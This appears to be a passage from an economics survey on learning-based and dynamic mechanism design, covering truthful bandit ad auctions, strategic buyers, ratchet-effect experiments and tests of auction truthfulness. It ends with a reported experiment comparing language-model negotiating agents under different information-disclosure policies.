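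The loss is total when one buyer and one seller trade a single good and the designer cannot subsidise them. A simple mechanism that isn't truthful tosses a coin to decide which of them makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Neither could gain more from any other mechanism than from making that offer, and each makes it half the time. Their combined gain is therefore at least half that of the best mechanism for their market in every perfect Bayesian equilibrium. If the value and the cost are both uniformly distributed between 0 and 100, a buyer offers half her value, and the average combined gain is 12.5, compared with 14.1 for the best mechanism.

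A truthful mechanism has no such guarantee. Suppose it has to work for every distribution, and that the buyer's value is 10 and the seller's cost is 4. Let ρ be the probability that they trade, and suppose no pair that could gain from trading has a lower one. If the buyer claimed a value just above 4, she would still trade with probability at least ρ and would pay at most slightly more than 4, so reporting honestly must earn her at least 6ρ. By the same argument, the seller must earn at least 6ρ. But their total expected gain is only 6ρ, so ρ must be zero.

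A fixed price of 50 is truthful and also produces an average gain of 12.5 in the market above. But if values and costs ranged up to 10,000, hardly any seller would accept it. The buyer's offer adjusts to the market because she knows what sellers are likely to accept.

In other cases the loss is partial. *Revelation Gap for Pricing from Samples* (2021) studies a seller who knows nothing about a buyer except one value drawn from the same distribution as hers. The seller asks her to accept or refuse a price of 0.824 times that value before she sees the price. If values average 100, she accepts when hers is at least 82.4, so her decision depends on an average that the seller doesn't know. For a common class of distributions without heavy tails, this rule guarantees at least 77.2 percent of the best revenue, while no truthful rule can guarantee more than 64.8 percent. Hartline puts the gap in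 this case between 16 and 31 percent. When buyers have limited budgets and the aim is to give the good to whoever values it most, the known bounds are much further apart, at 1 and 63 percent.

The gap depends on which mechanisms count as reasonable. If the designer may ask participants to report the distribution and check their answers against each other, it can sometimes do as well as if it had known the distribution. Hartline considers this a fault in the model, since it lets the designer get around the ignorance the model is supposed to capture.

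## Learning prices and values from participants who respond strategically

A designer who doesn't know the market at first can learn from participants' bids and choices. Participants who know this may try to mislead the designer, like the buyer who valued a good at 10 but bid 5 to keep her later price down. How much the designer loses depends on how patient the participants are and on whether they look ahead or learn by trial and error.

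### Measuring the cost of learning

Rosa and Sven both want to advertise in the only slot on a website. Rosa values a click at 10 and Sven at 8. Visitors click on Rosa's advertisement 5 percent of the time and on Sven's 7.5 percent of the time, but at first nobody knows these rates. Showing Rosa's advertisement is worth 0.5 on average and showing Sven's is worth 0.6, so a site owner who knew the rates would always show Sven's.

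Regret is the total the best fixed rule would have earned minus the total the designer's method earns. If the site shows Rosa's advertisement 10,000 times before settling on Sven's, its regret is 1,000.

Statisticians call this kind of choice a multi-armed bandit problem. The site has to balance exploration (trying advertisements to learn their click rates) against exploitation (showing the one that looks best). When the values are known, good algorithms keep regret over T rounds to about √T, ignoring constants and logarithms. One of them, UCB1, adds a bonus to each option's estimated payoff and shows the option with the highest sum. The bonus shrinks as the site tries an option more often, so options that look poor get only a few more trials, and almost every round both explores and exploits.

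Advertisers' values are private, however, so the site has to ask for them, and ensuring that advertisers report truthfully can raise regret from about √T to about T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000.

### Why exploration has to ignore bids

Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins (2008), in *Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms*, study a site that asks each advertiser once at the start for her value per click. The site then shows advertisements for T rounds and charges the advertisers at the end. The paper requires that reporting her true value be each advertiser's best choice whatever the others bid and whatever visitors would have clicked on, so advertisers don't need beliefs about click rates to decide what to bid.

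If C(x) is the number of clicks an advertiser would get with a bid of x, the only payment that keeps her honest, and charges nothing to someone who values clicks at zero, is

b × C(b) − ∫ from 0 to b of C(x) dx

The site therefore has to know how many clicks she would have received at every lower bid. Suppose it has only two visitors, both of whom would click on Rosa's advertisement. It shows the first visitor the advertisement with the higher bid. If that is Rosa's, the second visitor sees it too. If it is Sven's, the second visitor sees it only if the first clicked on it, and otherwise sees Rosa's. Rosa bids 10 and Sven bids 8, so Rosa gets two clicks.

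If the first visitor would have clicked on Sven's advertisement, Rosa would have got no clicks with a bid below 8, so she should pay 8 for each of her two clicks, 16 in total. If the visitor would have ignored it, she would have got one click even with a bid below 8, so she should pay 8 for the other click only. The site cannot tell which is true, because it never showed that visitor Sven's advertisement.

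No fixed charge solves the problem. If the site always charges 16, Rosa gains 4 by bidding honestly, but she would gain 10 by bidding very low when the visitor would have ignored Sven. If it always charges 8, someone who values a click at 6 can bid more than 8 and gain 4 when an honest bid would earn her nothing. A charge of 12 would work on average if the visitor clicked on Sven's advertisement half the time, but the site is still trying to learn that rate.

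Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins call a round influential if its result can change which advertisement the site shows later. They prove that with two advertisers, a mechanism without randomness can be truthful only if bids do not affect the choice in any influential round. If Rosa could take over such a round by bidding more, her payment would depend on a click the site did not observe. A higher bid can never lose her a showing, so the missing click would shift her results in the same direction at every lower bid, and the errors could not cancel out. The proof assumes that the rule for choosing advertisements does not depend on the currency unit, and it excludes some rules that behave oddly when bids tie.

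The site must therefore explore without regard to bids, and it cannot use anything it learns after exploration ends. Each exploration round may waste a showing on an advertiser with a low bid. After N exploration rounds, the site's estimates are off by about 1/√N, so it loses about T/√N over the remaining rounds. Ignoring constants, the total loss N + T/√N is smallest when N is on the order of T^(2/3), and the loss is then also on the order of T^(2/3). For a million rounds, the best N is about 6,300 and the total loss is about 18,900.

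A simple mechanism comes within logarithmic factors of this limit. Suppose the site shows each advertisement 1,000 times for free and records 50 clicks for Rosa and 75 for Sven. It multiplies each bid by the number of clicks, which gives 10 × 50 = 500 for Rosa and 8 × 75 = 600 for Sven. Sven gets all the remaining rounds and pays 500 ÷ 75 = 6.67 per click, the lowest bid that would still have won. Because the weights of 50 and 75 do not depend on anyone's bid, this is a second-price auction with fixed weights, and bidding truthfully is a dominant strategy.

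Devanur and Kakade (2009), in *The Price of Truthfulness for Pay-Per-Click Auctions*, independently found the same rate for a seller who wants revenue. They compare the seller's revenue with that of a second-price auction run with known click rates, which would earn 0.5 a round from Sven. Their lower bound also holds for two advertisers if the auction has a small constant chance of not being truthful. They call the extra factor of T^(1/6), which is 10 over a million rounds, the price of truthfulness.

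For more than two advertisers, the proof of Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins also assumes that no advertiser can change her bid in a way that moves a showing from one rival to another. They leave open whether the bound holds without this assumption.

*A Dominant Strategy Truthful, Deterministic Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanism with Logarithmic Regret* (2017) measures regret differently, which explains its apparent conflict with these results. Its measure excludes losses from showing an advertisement that falls short of the best by less than a margin the designer chooses. The site then needs to explore only enough to detect larger differences, which takes on the order of log T rounds. With a margin of 0.01, the excluded losses could still reach 10,000 over a million rounds.

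### Letting chance set the payments

Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2010), in *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation*, bring regret back down to about √T by randomising. The site occasionally lowers a bid and observes the result, rather than calculating what would have happened at a lower bid.

Suppose the site has a one-in-ten chance of replacing Rosa's bid of 10 with a random lower number before it runs the auction. If it keeps her bid, it charges her 10 for each click, which is what a click is worth to her, so she gains nothing. If it replaces her bid, it pays her nine times her original bid, or 90, for each click she gets. Including the click's value of 10, she gains 100 per click.

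The lowered bid is still above 8 about 18 percent of the time. If the first visitor would have clicked on Sven's advertisement, Rosa gets two clicks in those cases and none otherwise, so her average gain is 0.1 × 0.18 × 200 = 3.6. If he would have ignored it, she also gets one click in the other 82 percent, and her average gain is 11.8. The exact payments of 16 and 8 would have left her 4 and 12. The gains differ slightly because lowering bids changes the rule slightly, and the payments match the changed rule exactly. These figures leave out the chance that the site lowers Sven's bid too. The site never has to guess whether the visitor would have clicked on Sven's advertisement, because it has shown it to him whenever the answer matters.

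The method works with any rule under which a higher bid never brings fewer clicks. UCB1 meets this condition on average, but not for every sequence of clicks. If visitors would ignore an advertisement in the first round and click on it in the second, the advertiser may do better by losing the first round. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins designed a rule that avoids this. Advertisements take turns, and the site drops one when even an optimistic estimate of its payoff is below a pessimistic estimate of another's. Its turns then go to a surviving advertisement, but the site ignores clicks from those extra turns when estimating payoffs. This keeps regret near √T and makes honest bidding the best strategy for every sequence of clicks.

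This method can produce extreme payments. To keep regret near √T, the chance of changing a bid has to be about 1/T. If an auction lasts a million rounds, an advertiser pays her full bid for every click in all but one auction in a million, and in that one she receives almost a million times her bid per click. An honest advertiser never loses money, but one who ignores such a small chance will treat this as a first-price auction and bid less than her value. The seller can lose heavily in a single auction, although running many auctions spreads this risk. Changing bids more often makes the payments steadier but the allocation worse, and Christopher Wilkens and Balu Sivan proved in 2012 that no general method of this kind offers a better worst-case trade-off.

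In all these mechanisms, advertisers know their values from the start and bid once. Unlike Ann, they don't have to report new information as it arrives, so the designer learns about the visitors, not the advertisers.

### Pricing to one buyer who sees the seller learning

Many auctions for online advertising have only one bidder, so only the seller's reserve price raises revenue. In *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013) study a seller that offers a price to the same buyer in each of T rounds. The seller does not know the buyer's value or how likely each value is. It announces its learning algorithm in advance and sticks to it.

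Ordinary bandit algorithms can achieve low regret against a strategic buyer and still earn the seller little. Suppose a buyer with a value of 8 refuses every price above 1. The algorithm learns that higher prices earn nothing and settles near 1. Regret is low because 1 was the best fixed price given those refusals, but the seller earns only about 1 per sale from a buyer who values the item at 8. Amin and colleagues therefore define strategic regret, which compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from an honest buyer.

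Their simplest algorithm starts at the highest possible price, lowers it by a fixed percentage after each refusal, and keeps it constant after an acceptance. Suppose the buyer's value v never changes and she discounts each further round by γ. If she accepts a price of p, she gains v − p in every round. If she refuses once more, she gets the lower price βp from the next round. She therefore accepts as soon as

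p ≤ v × (1 − γ) / (1 − γβ)

Suppose a buyer's value is 8, prices start at 10, each refusal lowers the price by 1 percent, and there are 10,000 rounds. An honest buyer would pay 80,000 in total at a price of 8.

| Buyer's discount factor | Price she finally accepts | Share of the 80,000 that the seller collects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.32 | 91% |
| 0.99 | 4.01 | 50% |
| 0.999 | 0.73 | 9% |

The seller does not discount, so its advantage comes entirely from the buyer's impatience. Amin and colleagues argue that advertisers are often impatient, for example when they want to reach people who have just looked at their products. They measure the buyer's patience by her horizon, the sum 1 + γ + γ² and so on, which is about 10, 100 and 1,000 in the three cases. They prove that any algorithm's strategic regret is at least of the order of this horizon. If the buyer doesn't discount, regret grows in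 proportion to T, because she can treat the whole algorithm as one large offer, and a seller who does not know her value cannot collect all of it in a single sale.

When the buyer's value is drawn afresh each round, the seller can separate exploration from exploitation, as in the click auctions. Amin and colleagues divide the rounds into phases, each twice as long as the last. In each phase, the seller tries every price on its list for a while, then charges the price that earned the most until the phase ends. The buyer has no reason to lie in the second part, because her decisions there affect no later price. In the first part, lying means giving up purchases now to get lower prices later, which benefits her only if she is patient enough. Longer trials increase her loss from lying but also reduce the seller's revenue.

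Later algorithms do much better when the buyer's value is fixed. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) shows that no algorithm that only lowers its prices can have regret below the order of √T. It proposes a different algorithm that comes within a factor of log T of the lower bound for all algorithms. This algorithm discourages false refusals by repeating a refused price many times before offering a lower one. Suppose a refused price stays in force for 50 rounds, and a buyer has a value of 8 and a discount factor of 0.9. If she refuses, she can at best get the good free forever after those rounds, which is worth 80 at that point but only 0.9⁵⁰ × 80 = 0.41 today. She therefore accepts any price that leaves her more than 0.41.

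According to *Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders*, the best possible regret in this case is of order log log T, which barely grows with T. The seller can reach it by combining such penalties with a search that Robert Kleinberg and Tom Leighton designed for honest buyers. With values scaled so that the highest possible is 1, the seller raises the price in equal steps until the buyer refuses, then returns to the last price she accepted and continues with the square of the previous step. In each phase, the seller loses at most 1 in total from accepted prices below the buyer's value, and at most 1 more from the refusal. The steps shrink so fast, from 1/4 to 1/16, 1/256 and 1/65,536, that about six phases are enough for a million rounds.

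The same work extends the method to several bidders with fixed values. In each round, the seller selects one bidder and sets the others' reserves too high for them to want to bid, so the auction becomes an offer to a single buyer.

### Setting one bidder's reserve from the others' bids

When several similar bidders compete, the seller can learn about each from the others. Suppose two bidders' values are spread evenly between 0 and the same upper limit, which is equally likely to be 10 or 20, and the seller doesn't know which. The best reserve price is 5 if the limit is 10 and 10 if it is 20, and a seller who knows the limit earns an average of 6.25 per auction. A seller who has to set the same reserve in both cases does best with 6, which earns an average of 5.90.

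If the seller sets Tess's reserve using only the past bids of her rival, Uma, Tess cannot lower it by bidding less. But Tess's bids now set Uma's reserve, and Tess may want to raise it. Suppose the good is worth 6 to Tess and 8 to Uma, and Tess has earlier bid so high that Uma's reserve is 9. Uma bids 8 and misses her reserve. If the good then goes to the next bidder, Tess gets it. The seller can prevent this by letting only the highest bidder win. The good then goes unsold, and Tess gains nothing from having raised Uma's reserve. Yash Kanoria and Hamid Nazerzadeh proposed reserves of this kind and found that a seller who learns them from bids can earn much more than with the best fixed reserve.

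The scheme needs at least two active bidders with similar values, and they must not collude. If they all agree to bid low, all their reserves fall. The scheme also can't help in an auction with a single regular bidder, where the seller has to rely on the bidder's impatience.

### Participants who learn by trial and error

The participants considered so far plan ahead and understand the designer's algorithm. Many bidders instead use software that repeats whatever has worked. A learning method has no regret if, over a long period, its average payoff is at least as high as that of any fixed action. One common method gives each action a weight that grows exponentially with the total payoff the action would have earned so far, and chooses actions at random in proportion to their weights. A participant can use this method without any beliefs about the others.

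This does not protect her from a seller who understands how she learns. Suppose Vera can buy a good on each of 800 days. It is worth 10 to her on half of the days and 4 on the others, in random order. The best fixed price is 10, which earns the seller 4,000. She learns separately for each value, and she buys as long as buying would have earned her more in the past than not buying.

The seller gives the good away for the first 400 days and charges 20 from then on. By day 400, buying has earned Vera 2,000 on the days when her value was 10. She loses 10 on each such day afterwards, but her total from those days stays positive until the last day, so she keeps buying and pays 20 on 200 days. On the days when her value is 4, buying has earned her 800. She now loses 16 each time, which uses up the 800 after 50 purchases, and she stops. She pays 5,000 altogether, more than the seller could earn with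 any fixed price, and her total gain is zero. Yet she has no regret, because she would have gained no more by never buying or by always buying.

Mark Braverman and three co-authors showed in 2018 that a seller with a more elaborate menu can collect almost the full value of the good, 5,600 in this example, from any learner who nearly always picks the action with the best past total. They also constructed a different no-regret method against which no seller can do better than repeating its best one-day price. If learners of the first kind never bid more than their value, the seller cannot collect as much, but it may still beat the best fixed price by lowering prices gradually.

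The seller's plan earns nothing from a buyer who looks ahead, because she takes the free goods and stops on day 400. Balu Sivan's lecture slides *Dynamic Mechanism Design* present an auction by Shipra Agrawal, Constantinos Daskalakis, Vahab Mirrokni and Sivan that earns something from each kind of buyer. It assumes that the buyer's value is drawn afresh each round and that the seller knows the distribution. For any α between 0 and 1, it earns at least

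- a share 1 − α of the buyer's average value, if she takes at least the next round into account
- α/2 times the best one-day revenue, if she considers only today or follows an ordinary no-regret method

The first guarantee also covers learners who compare their earnings with what they would have earned by following another strategy from the start, given how the seller would have responded. If the value is distributed like that of the first phone in the earlier example, it averages 10, but no fixed price earns more than 2. With α at 2/3, the auction then earns at least 3.33 a round from a buyer who looks ahead and about 0.67 from one who doesn't. Some trade-off is unavoidable. For some distributions, an auction that earns a share 1 − α of the average value from a fully forward-looking buyer cannot earn more than 2α times the best single-round revenue from a buyer who considers only the current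 round.

Participants can also benefit from learning. They may infer what the designer knows from repeated outcomes, and Doval and Smolin note that bidders who learn can exploit auction formats that are truthful only for a single round.

### Mechanisms without a common prior

In 2020, Modibo Camara, Jason Hartline and Aleck Johnsen replaced the common prior, a set of probabilities that the designer and participants share, with assumptions about what participants learn from experience. Each day, a designer announces a policy, a participant responds, and then both see the state of the world, such as whether demand was high. The approach requires no assumptions about how the state changes from day to day.

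Each day the designer forecasts the state from its history and chooses the policy that would be best if everyone believed the forecast. The forecasts must be calibrated, meaning that demand is high on about 70 percent of the days for which the forecast was 70 percent. The participant must have no regret in a stronger sense than Vera. For all the days with a given forecast on which she took a given action, she must not wish she had always taken some other action. On the 70 percent days she then behaves roughly like someone who believes the forecast, although she may have no beliefs at all. In the simplest version, she must also be unable to predict the state better than the designer. Natalie Collina, Aaron Roth and Han Shao made the approach much more practical in 2024 by removing an exponential dependence on the number of possible states.

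Regret methods can also replace a prior when participants do plan ahead. If past decisions do not affect anyone's value, the dynamic pivot mechanism just charges a VCG payment at each date and needs no probabilities. *Prior-free dynamic allocation under limited liability* (Chassang and Kapon, 2022) studies the case where people can pay only out of what they produce. For example, a farmer whose water use costs her neighbours 3 cannot pay if her harvest fails.

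In each period, their designer chooses the best allocation for a randomly drawn group of participants. The designer keeps a running total of the output lost by leaving people out and, for each participant, a running total of the harm she has caused the others minus what she has paid. It treats these totals as regrets and chooses the group and the payments so that none of them grows in proportion to time. As a participant's unpaid harm builds up, the designer becomes more likely to ignore her reports, but it soon includes her again if she resumes paying. Honest reporting is then an approximate equilibrium, where nobody can gain more than a small amount per period by lying, and the decisions are close to efficient.

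This works no matter how values change over time, as long as the designer's decisions don't affect them, so it does not cover Ann, who learns her value only by using the machine. Csóka's prior-free version of the guaranteed-utility mechanism does cover her case, but its guarantee is weaker. Chassang and Kapon's mechanism also has other equilibria, in which participants collude by taking turns.

### Payments that adapt to several participants

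In a second-price auction, a poor estimate of the best reserve price reduces revenue but gives bidders no reason to lie, provided their own bids do not affect the estimate. Other mechanisms need accurate probabilities to keep participants honest. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) shows how to learn these probabilities while keeping their reports truthful. In its main example, a company pays several people to label images and never learns the right labels, so it can only compare their reports.

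Suppose a company asks two people to label each image as one of two equally common kinds, and pays each of them a reward when their labels match. Each person will look at an image properly, rather than guess, only if doing so raises their expected pay by at least 0.3. Their labels match 80 percent of the time if both look, and half the time if one guesses. The reward must therefore be at least 0.3 ÷ (0.8 − 0.5) = 1 to make looking worthwhile.

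If the company knows only that the match rate is between 70 and 90 percent, it has to pay a reward of 1.5 to cover the worst case, which raises the average payment per person and image from 0.8 to 1.2. Once it has narrowed the range to between 78 and 82 percent, a reward of 1.07 is enough, and the average payment falls to 0.86. The width of the range shrinks in proportion to 1/√t after t images, so the total overpayment over T images grows like √T.

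Han and colleagues turn this into a general method. At each stage, the designer finds the cheapest payments that would make participants report truthfully under every distribution consistent with the data so far. Reports are truthful with high probability, and regret for N participants is about N√T, which they prove is the best possible rate.

The result assumes that participants care only about the current round. A patient labeller might deliberately disagree for a while, because if the company came to believe that honest labels match only 70 percent of the time, it would raise the reward from 1 to 1.5. Han and colleagues do not address this kind of lie, which also made learning from a patient buyer so expensive.

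### Choosing what to assume

| What the designer assumes about participants | Method | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| They know their values, bid once, and must find honesty best for every sequence of clicks | Free exploration, then a second-price auction | Regret of about T^(2/3) |
| The same, but they care only about average payoffs | Occasionally lowered bids with large rebates | Regret of about √T |
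| One buyer with a fixed value, much less patient than the seller | Repeating refused prices | Regret of about log log T |
| Several similar bidders who do not collude | Reserves based on the others' bids | Learning that gives no bidder a reason to shade |
| They choose whatever has paid best so far | Low prices first, high prices later | Up to almost the full value of the good |
| They may look ahead or not, and the designer cannot tell | Agrawal and colleagues' auction | A guaranteed share from each kind |
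| They have no internal regret and see the same history as the designer | Policies based on calibrated forecasts | No common prior needed |
| They care only about the current round | Payments that cover the remaining uncertainty | Honest reports, with regret of about N√T |

Errors about patience cost the seller the most. Repeating a refused price 50 times deters a buyer with a discount factor of 0.9, because waiting 50 rounds cuts the prize to 0.41. If her factor is 0.999, the same prize is worth about 7,600 today, so she will wait. Vera's seller would earn 4,000 from a fixed price of 10 whether she looks back or ahead. Its plan to give the good away first earns 5,000 if the seller is right about how she learns and nothing if it is wrong. A seller who knows the distribution of values would therefore need to be at least 80 percent sure of how she learns for the plan to be worth trying.

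## Testing for untruthful behaviour in experiments and markets

A designer can test whether participants look ahead and hide private information, but can't observe that information directly. If a worker fills 28 envelopes in ten minutes, her employer can't see whether she could have filled 40. Researchers therefore assign people their types in a laboratory, compare groups that have different amounts to gain from hiding, or vary bids and record the profits.

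### Hiding ability in the laboratory

Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999), in *Gaming against managers in incentive systems*, had Chinese students and managers play the roles of firms and planners in a game modelled on the ratchet effect in central planning. In the game's pooling equilibrium, productive firms produce no more than unproductive ones.

Players moved towards that equilibrium slowly and never fully reached it. Multiplying the payments by five made players more strategic from the start. Describing the game as one between planners and managers, instead of in neutral terms, also made managers play more strategically but made little difference to students. A short trial with beginners and small stakes will therefore probably understate how much experienced participants hold back. The players chose output levels but did no actual work, so the experiment does not measure how much a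 ratchet reduces real output.

Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, tested whether competition stops workers from hiding their ability. A worker of high or low ability chose a high or low output, and the firm then chose a high or low fee to charge the worker in the second period. Many high-ability workers chose the low output to avoid the high fee. When the experimenters introduced competition among firms and workers, this behaviour almost disappeared. This matches the prediction from Lena's case, in which a second workshop opened next door. Because the experiment had only two levels of ability and output, it could not measure how far people hold back.

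### Stopping at 29 envelopes

In *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, Cardella and Depew (2016) paid 229 participants, most of them young adults, to assemble fundraising letters for a university in two ten-minute periods. Everyone earned 20 cents a letter in the first period. Some kept that rate in the second period whatever they did. Others knew that it would fall to 10 cents if too many letters were finished in the first.

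| Who could lose the higher rate | People | What triggered the cut | Average letters in period one | Share of people who made 29 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 42 | – | 34.6 | 24% |
| Each person separately | 45 | Making more than 29 | 29.4 | 71% |
| A group of seven | 42 | Four or more members making more than 29 | 33.5 | 29% |
| A group of seven who could talk first | 49 | Four or more members making more than 29 | 31.7 | 53% |

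Holding back paid more under the individual rule. At the average speeds of the people whose rate was safe, someone would earn about $14.70 over both periods by stopping at 29 letters in the first, compared with about $11.40 by working at full speed throughout. The clearest evidence that people held back is that 16 of the 45 under the individual rule made 28 or 29 letters, compared with one of the 42 whose rate was safe.

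Under the group rule, each member could work as hard as possible and hope that the others would hold back. Most did so, and average output did not differ significantly from that of the people whose rate was safe. The rule resembles setting one bidder's reserve price from the other bidders' bids, because a participant's own action has less effect on the terms she will face. Both are vulnerable to collusion. After three minutes of private conversation, many members restricted their output together, although nobody could check who had kept to the agreement.

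Holding back also made people slower later. In the second period, those under the individual rule averaged 39.8 letters, compared with 44.6 for those whose rate was guaranteed. Some people under the individual rule now received a lower rate, which could have caused part of the gap, so Cardella and Depew ran a fifth group of 51 people whose rate was certain to fall to 10 cents. That group averaged 43.6 letters. People under the individual rule had practised less in the first period and were about 9 percent slower than the fifth group, although most of them still earned 20 cents.

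The employer in this experiment did not learn anything or break a promise, because the experimenters announced the cut-off and the pay cut in advance. The design therefore tests how workers respond to a ratchet, but not whether employers would create one. Cardella and Depew also describe a 1998 experiment by Chaudhuri, in which most workers revealed their ability through their output. Participants playing employers seldom raised their demands on productive workers, so those workers had little reason to hide their ability. A test for a ratchet effect has to check how both workers and employers behave.

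None of these experiments uses a dynamic pivot mechanism or a balanced team mechanism. They show that many people hold back when the rules reward it, but not whether people would recognise that honesty is best when payments depend on forecasts of everyone's future value, as Ann's and Ben's do.

### Holding back in real jobs

Outside the laboratory, researchers cannot assign abilities, so they look for people who do similar work but differ in how much they could gain by hiding their ability. In a field experiment by Bellemare and Shearer, which Cardella and Depew summarise, workers at a tree-planting firm planted fewer trees during a trial period when low output could raise their later pay per tree.

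Macartney (2015), in *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability*, studies a bonus scheme that North Carolina introduced in 1996. The principal and all the teachers at a school received a bonus if its test scores beat a target, which the state calculated from the same pupils' earlier scores. Better results this year therefore raised next year's target, but better-taught pupils also tend to do better the next year. Let γ be the share of a gain in scores that carries over to the next year, and α the amount by which the target rises for each extra point. The school's task next year becomes harder by

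α − γ

for each point gained now. If α is 0.9 and γ is 0.7, each extra point this year means finding another 0.2 next year. If the two are equal, the school has no reason to hold back.

The target applied to pupils only while they stayed at the school. Schools that end at grade five never face the higher target for their fifth-graders, who leave, while schools that run to grade eight face it the following year. Macartney compared fifth-grade scores at the two kinds of school before and after the scheme began, then subtracted the same comparison for an earlier grade to remove any trend that affected all grades at one kind of school.

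Fifth-grade scores rose by 4.7 to 5.9 percent of a standard deviation more at schools that end at grade five. For comparison, earlier research puts the contribution of teachers to test scores at 8 to 15 percent of a standard deviation. The gap does not measure the total loss from holding back, because schools that end at grade five still have a reason to hold back in earlier grades. Macartney did not observe effort directly, and principals could have moved their best teachers between grades, but Macartney attributes more than half of the gap to effort.

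*Incentives and Ratcheting in a Multiproduct Firm* (Brahm and Poblete, 2018) reports a field experiment that shows how people can seem not to respond to incentives. The experiment involved 53 salespeople at a Chilean drinks company. More than half of their pay depended on their sales of each product divided by a monthly goal. For two months, the researchers raised or lowered the goals for wine and spirits by 15 percent. If the goal for wine falls from 100 to 85, each wine sale counts for 18 percent more, so someone who thinks only about this month should sell more wine and fewer spirits.

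On average, the mix of sales did not change, because two opposite responses cancelled out. The researchers used 25 months of records to measure how much each supervisor had raised goals after good results. Salespeople whose supervisors had not raised goals this way sold more of the product whose goal had fallen. Those whose supervisors regularly raised goals sold less of it, because high sales would have brought them a higher goal later. Salespeople in their first year behaved as if goals would never rise, and the longer people had worked there, the more they took future goals into account.

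The researchers changed the goals but not the supervisors' habits, and there were only nine supervisors. Brahm and Poblete show that the company's matching of salespeople to supervisors was largely unrelated to the salespeople's characteristics, but supervisors who raised goals may still have differed in other ways that affected sales. With 53 people, the experiment could reliably detect only a change of about 6.4 percent or more in the ratio of wine sales to spirits sales, so it could have missed a small average response.

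Company records can also suggest a ratchet effect where there is none. Targets may rise after a good year because managers can now achieve more, in which case the new targets are no harder to meet than the old ones. Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2024), in *The Ratchet Effect*, use a model to show that earlier tests can produce this error. They suggest measuring how a manager's past results affect how difficult she thinks her targets are. In nine annual surveys of managers, from 2011 to 2019, targets rose after good results, but under the paper's test this is not enough to show that managers have a reason to hold back.

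Trust may weaken the ratchet effect. SF Magazine's *Reversing the Ratchet Effect* reports on a study of banks by Bol and Lill. When a bank beat its profitability target, the next target rose on average by 60 percent of the difference where trust was low and by 27 percent where trust was high. For a bank that achieved 8 percent against a target of 7 percent, the next target would be 7.6 percent with low trust and 7.27 percent with high trust. Managers who trusted their supervisors not to raise targets much also worked more steadily towards those targets. Trust seems to work here as a weak form of commitment, although supervisors may also earn trust by raising targets less.

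### Varying bids in advertising auctions

Online advertisers can run such tests themselves because they bid in so many auctions. Deng (2020), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design in Complex Environments*, describes advertising exchanges as complex black boxes. Advertisers want to check whether an exchange's bidding advice is in their interest. Exchanges traditionally used second-price auctions, but some have added reserve prices set from past bids. Deng develops statistical tests of whether a repeated auction rewards honest bidding and a measure of how far it falls short.

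To illustrate the principle with invented numbers, suppose an advertiser values each impression (one showing of her advertisement) at 10, and the highest rival bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 20. On day one, there is no reserve price, and she bids 9, 10 or 11 at random. On day two, the exchange runs a second-price auction with a reserve equal to 60 percent of her day-one bid, and she bids 10.

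| Bid on day one | Average profit on day one, if first-price | Average profit on day one, if second-price | Reserve on day two | Average profit on day two | Two-day total with second-price auctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.45 | 2.475 | 5.4 | 1.77 | 4.25 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 1.60 | 4.10 |
| 11 | −0.55 | 2.475 | 6.6 | 1.41 | 3.89 |

If the exchange secretly ran first-price auctions, bidders could tell from the day-one results, because a bid of 9 would earn more than a bid of 10. With second-price auctions, a bid of 10 earns the most on day one, so someone testing single auctions would find nothing wrong. But a bid of 9 earns 0.17 more on day two, which outweighs the 0.025 lost on day one.

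A complete test therefore checks both whether honesty is best within a round and whether past bids affect later profits, and Deng separates the two. If honesty is best in every round taken alone and past bids don't affect later profits, the advertiser cannot gain by shading its bids.

A bidder can test whether honest bidding is most profitable without knowing her true value. She can pick a hypothetical value, such as 10, calculate her profits from different bids as if it were correct, and see whether a bid of 10 does best. She should repeat this with other values, since honest bidding can be most profitable at some values and not at others.

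The second part needs a lot of data because a single auction's outcome varies far more than the gain from shading. In the example, the advertiser would need more than 5,000 pairs of auctions at each bid for the two-day gain of 0.15 to be twice its standard error. An advertiser might collect these quickly, but a company that bids for a licence every few years never could.

She also has to vary her bids so that each group of auctions has its own history. If she alternates between 9 and 11 from one account, the exchange may average her bids and set the same reserve for both groups. Later profits would then be the same in both, and the test would miss the effect. Separate accounts solve this only if the exchange does not link them.

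### Software agents that know too much

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes a week in December 2025 when Claude agents negotiated for about seventy people and closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000. The paper's own experiments test how much such agents should know about each other.

In one of them, three buyers and three sellers, all run by the same language model, can each trade one unit. Every buyer submits one bid and every seller one asking price. The auction matches the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. Pairs trade at the midpoint of their two prices until the auction reaches a pair whose bid is below the asking price. The experimenters told every agent to maximise its own gain and ran 30 markets under each of three disclosure policies. Under the first, agents knew only their own value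 or cost. Under the second, they also knew how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked. Under the third, they knew everyone's exact values and costs.

Honesty is not optimal in this auction under any of the policies. Suppose a buyer values a unit at 10 and a seller's cost is 4. If both are honest, they trade at 7. If the buyer bids 6, the price falls to 5. If she doesn't know the seller's exact cost, she risks losing the trade by bidding that low. If she knows the cost is 4, even a bid of 5 may look safe. But a seller who knows that she values the unit at 10 may ask for 9, and then they miss a trade worth 6 to them together.

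Exact figures lowered total gains for many of the models. The table shows the share of the highest possible gains that agents achieved.

| Model | Agents know the rankings | Agents know the exact figures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

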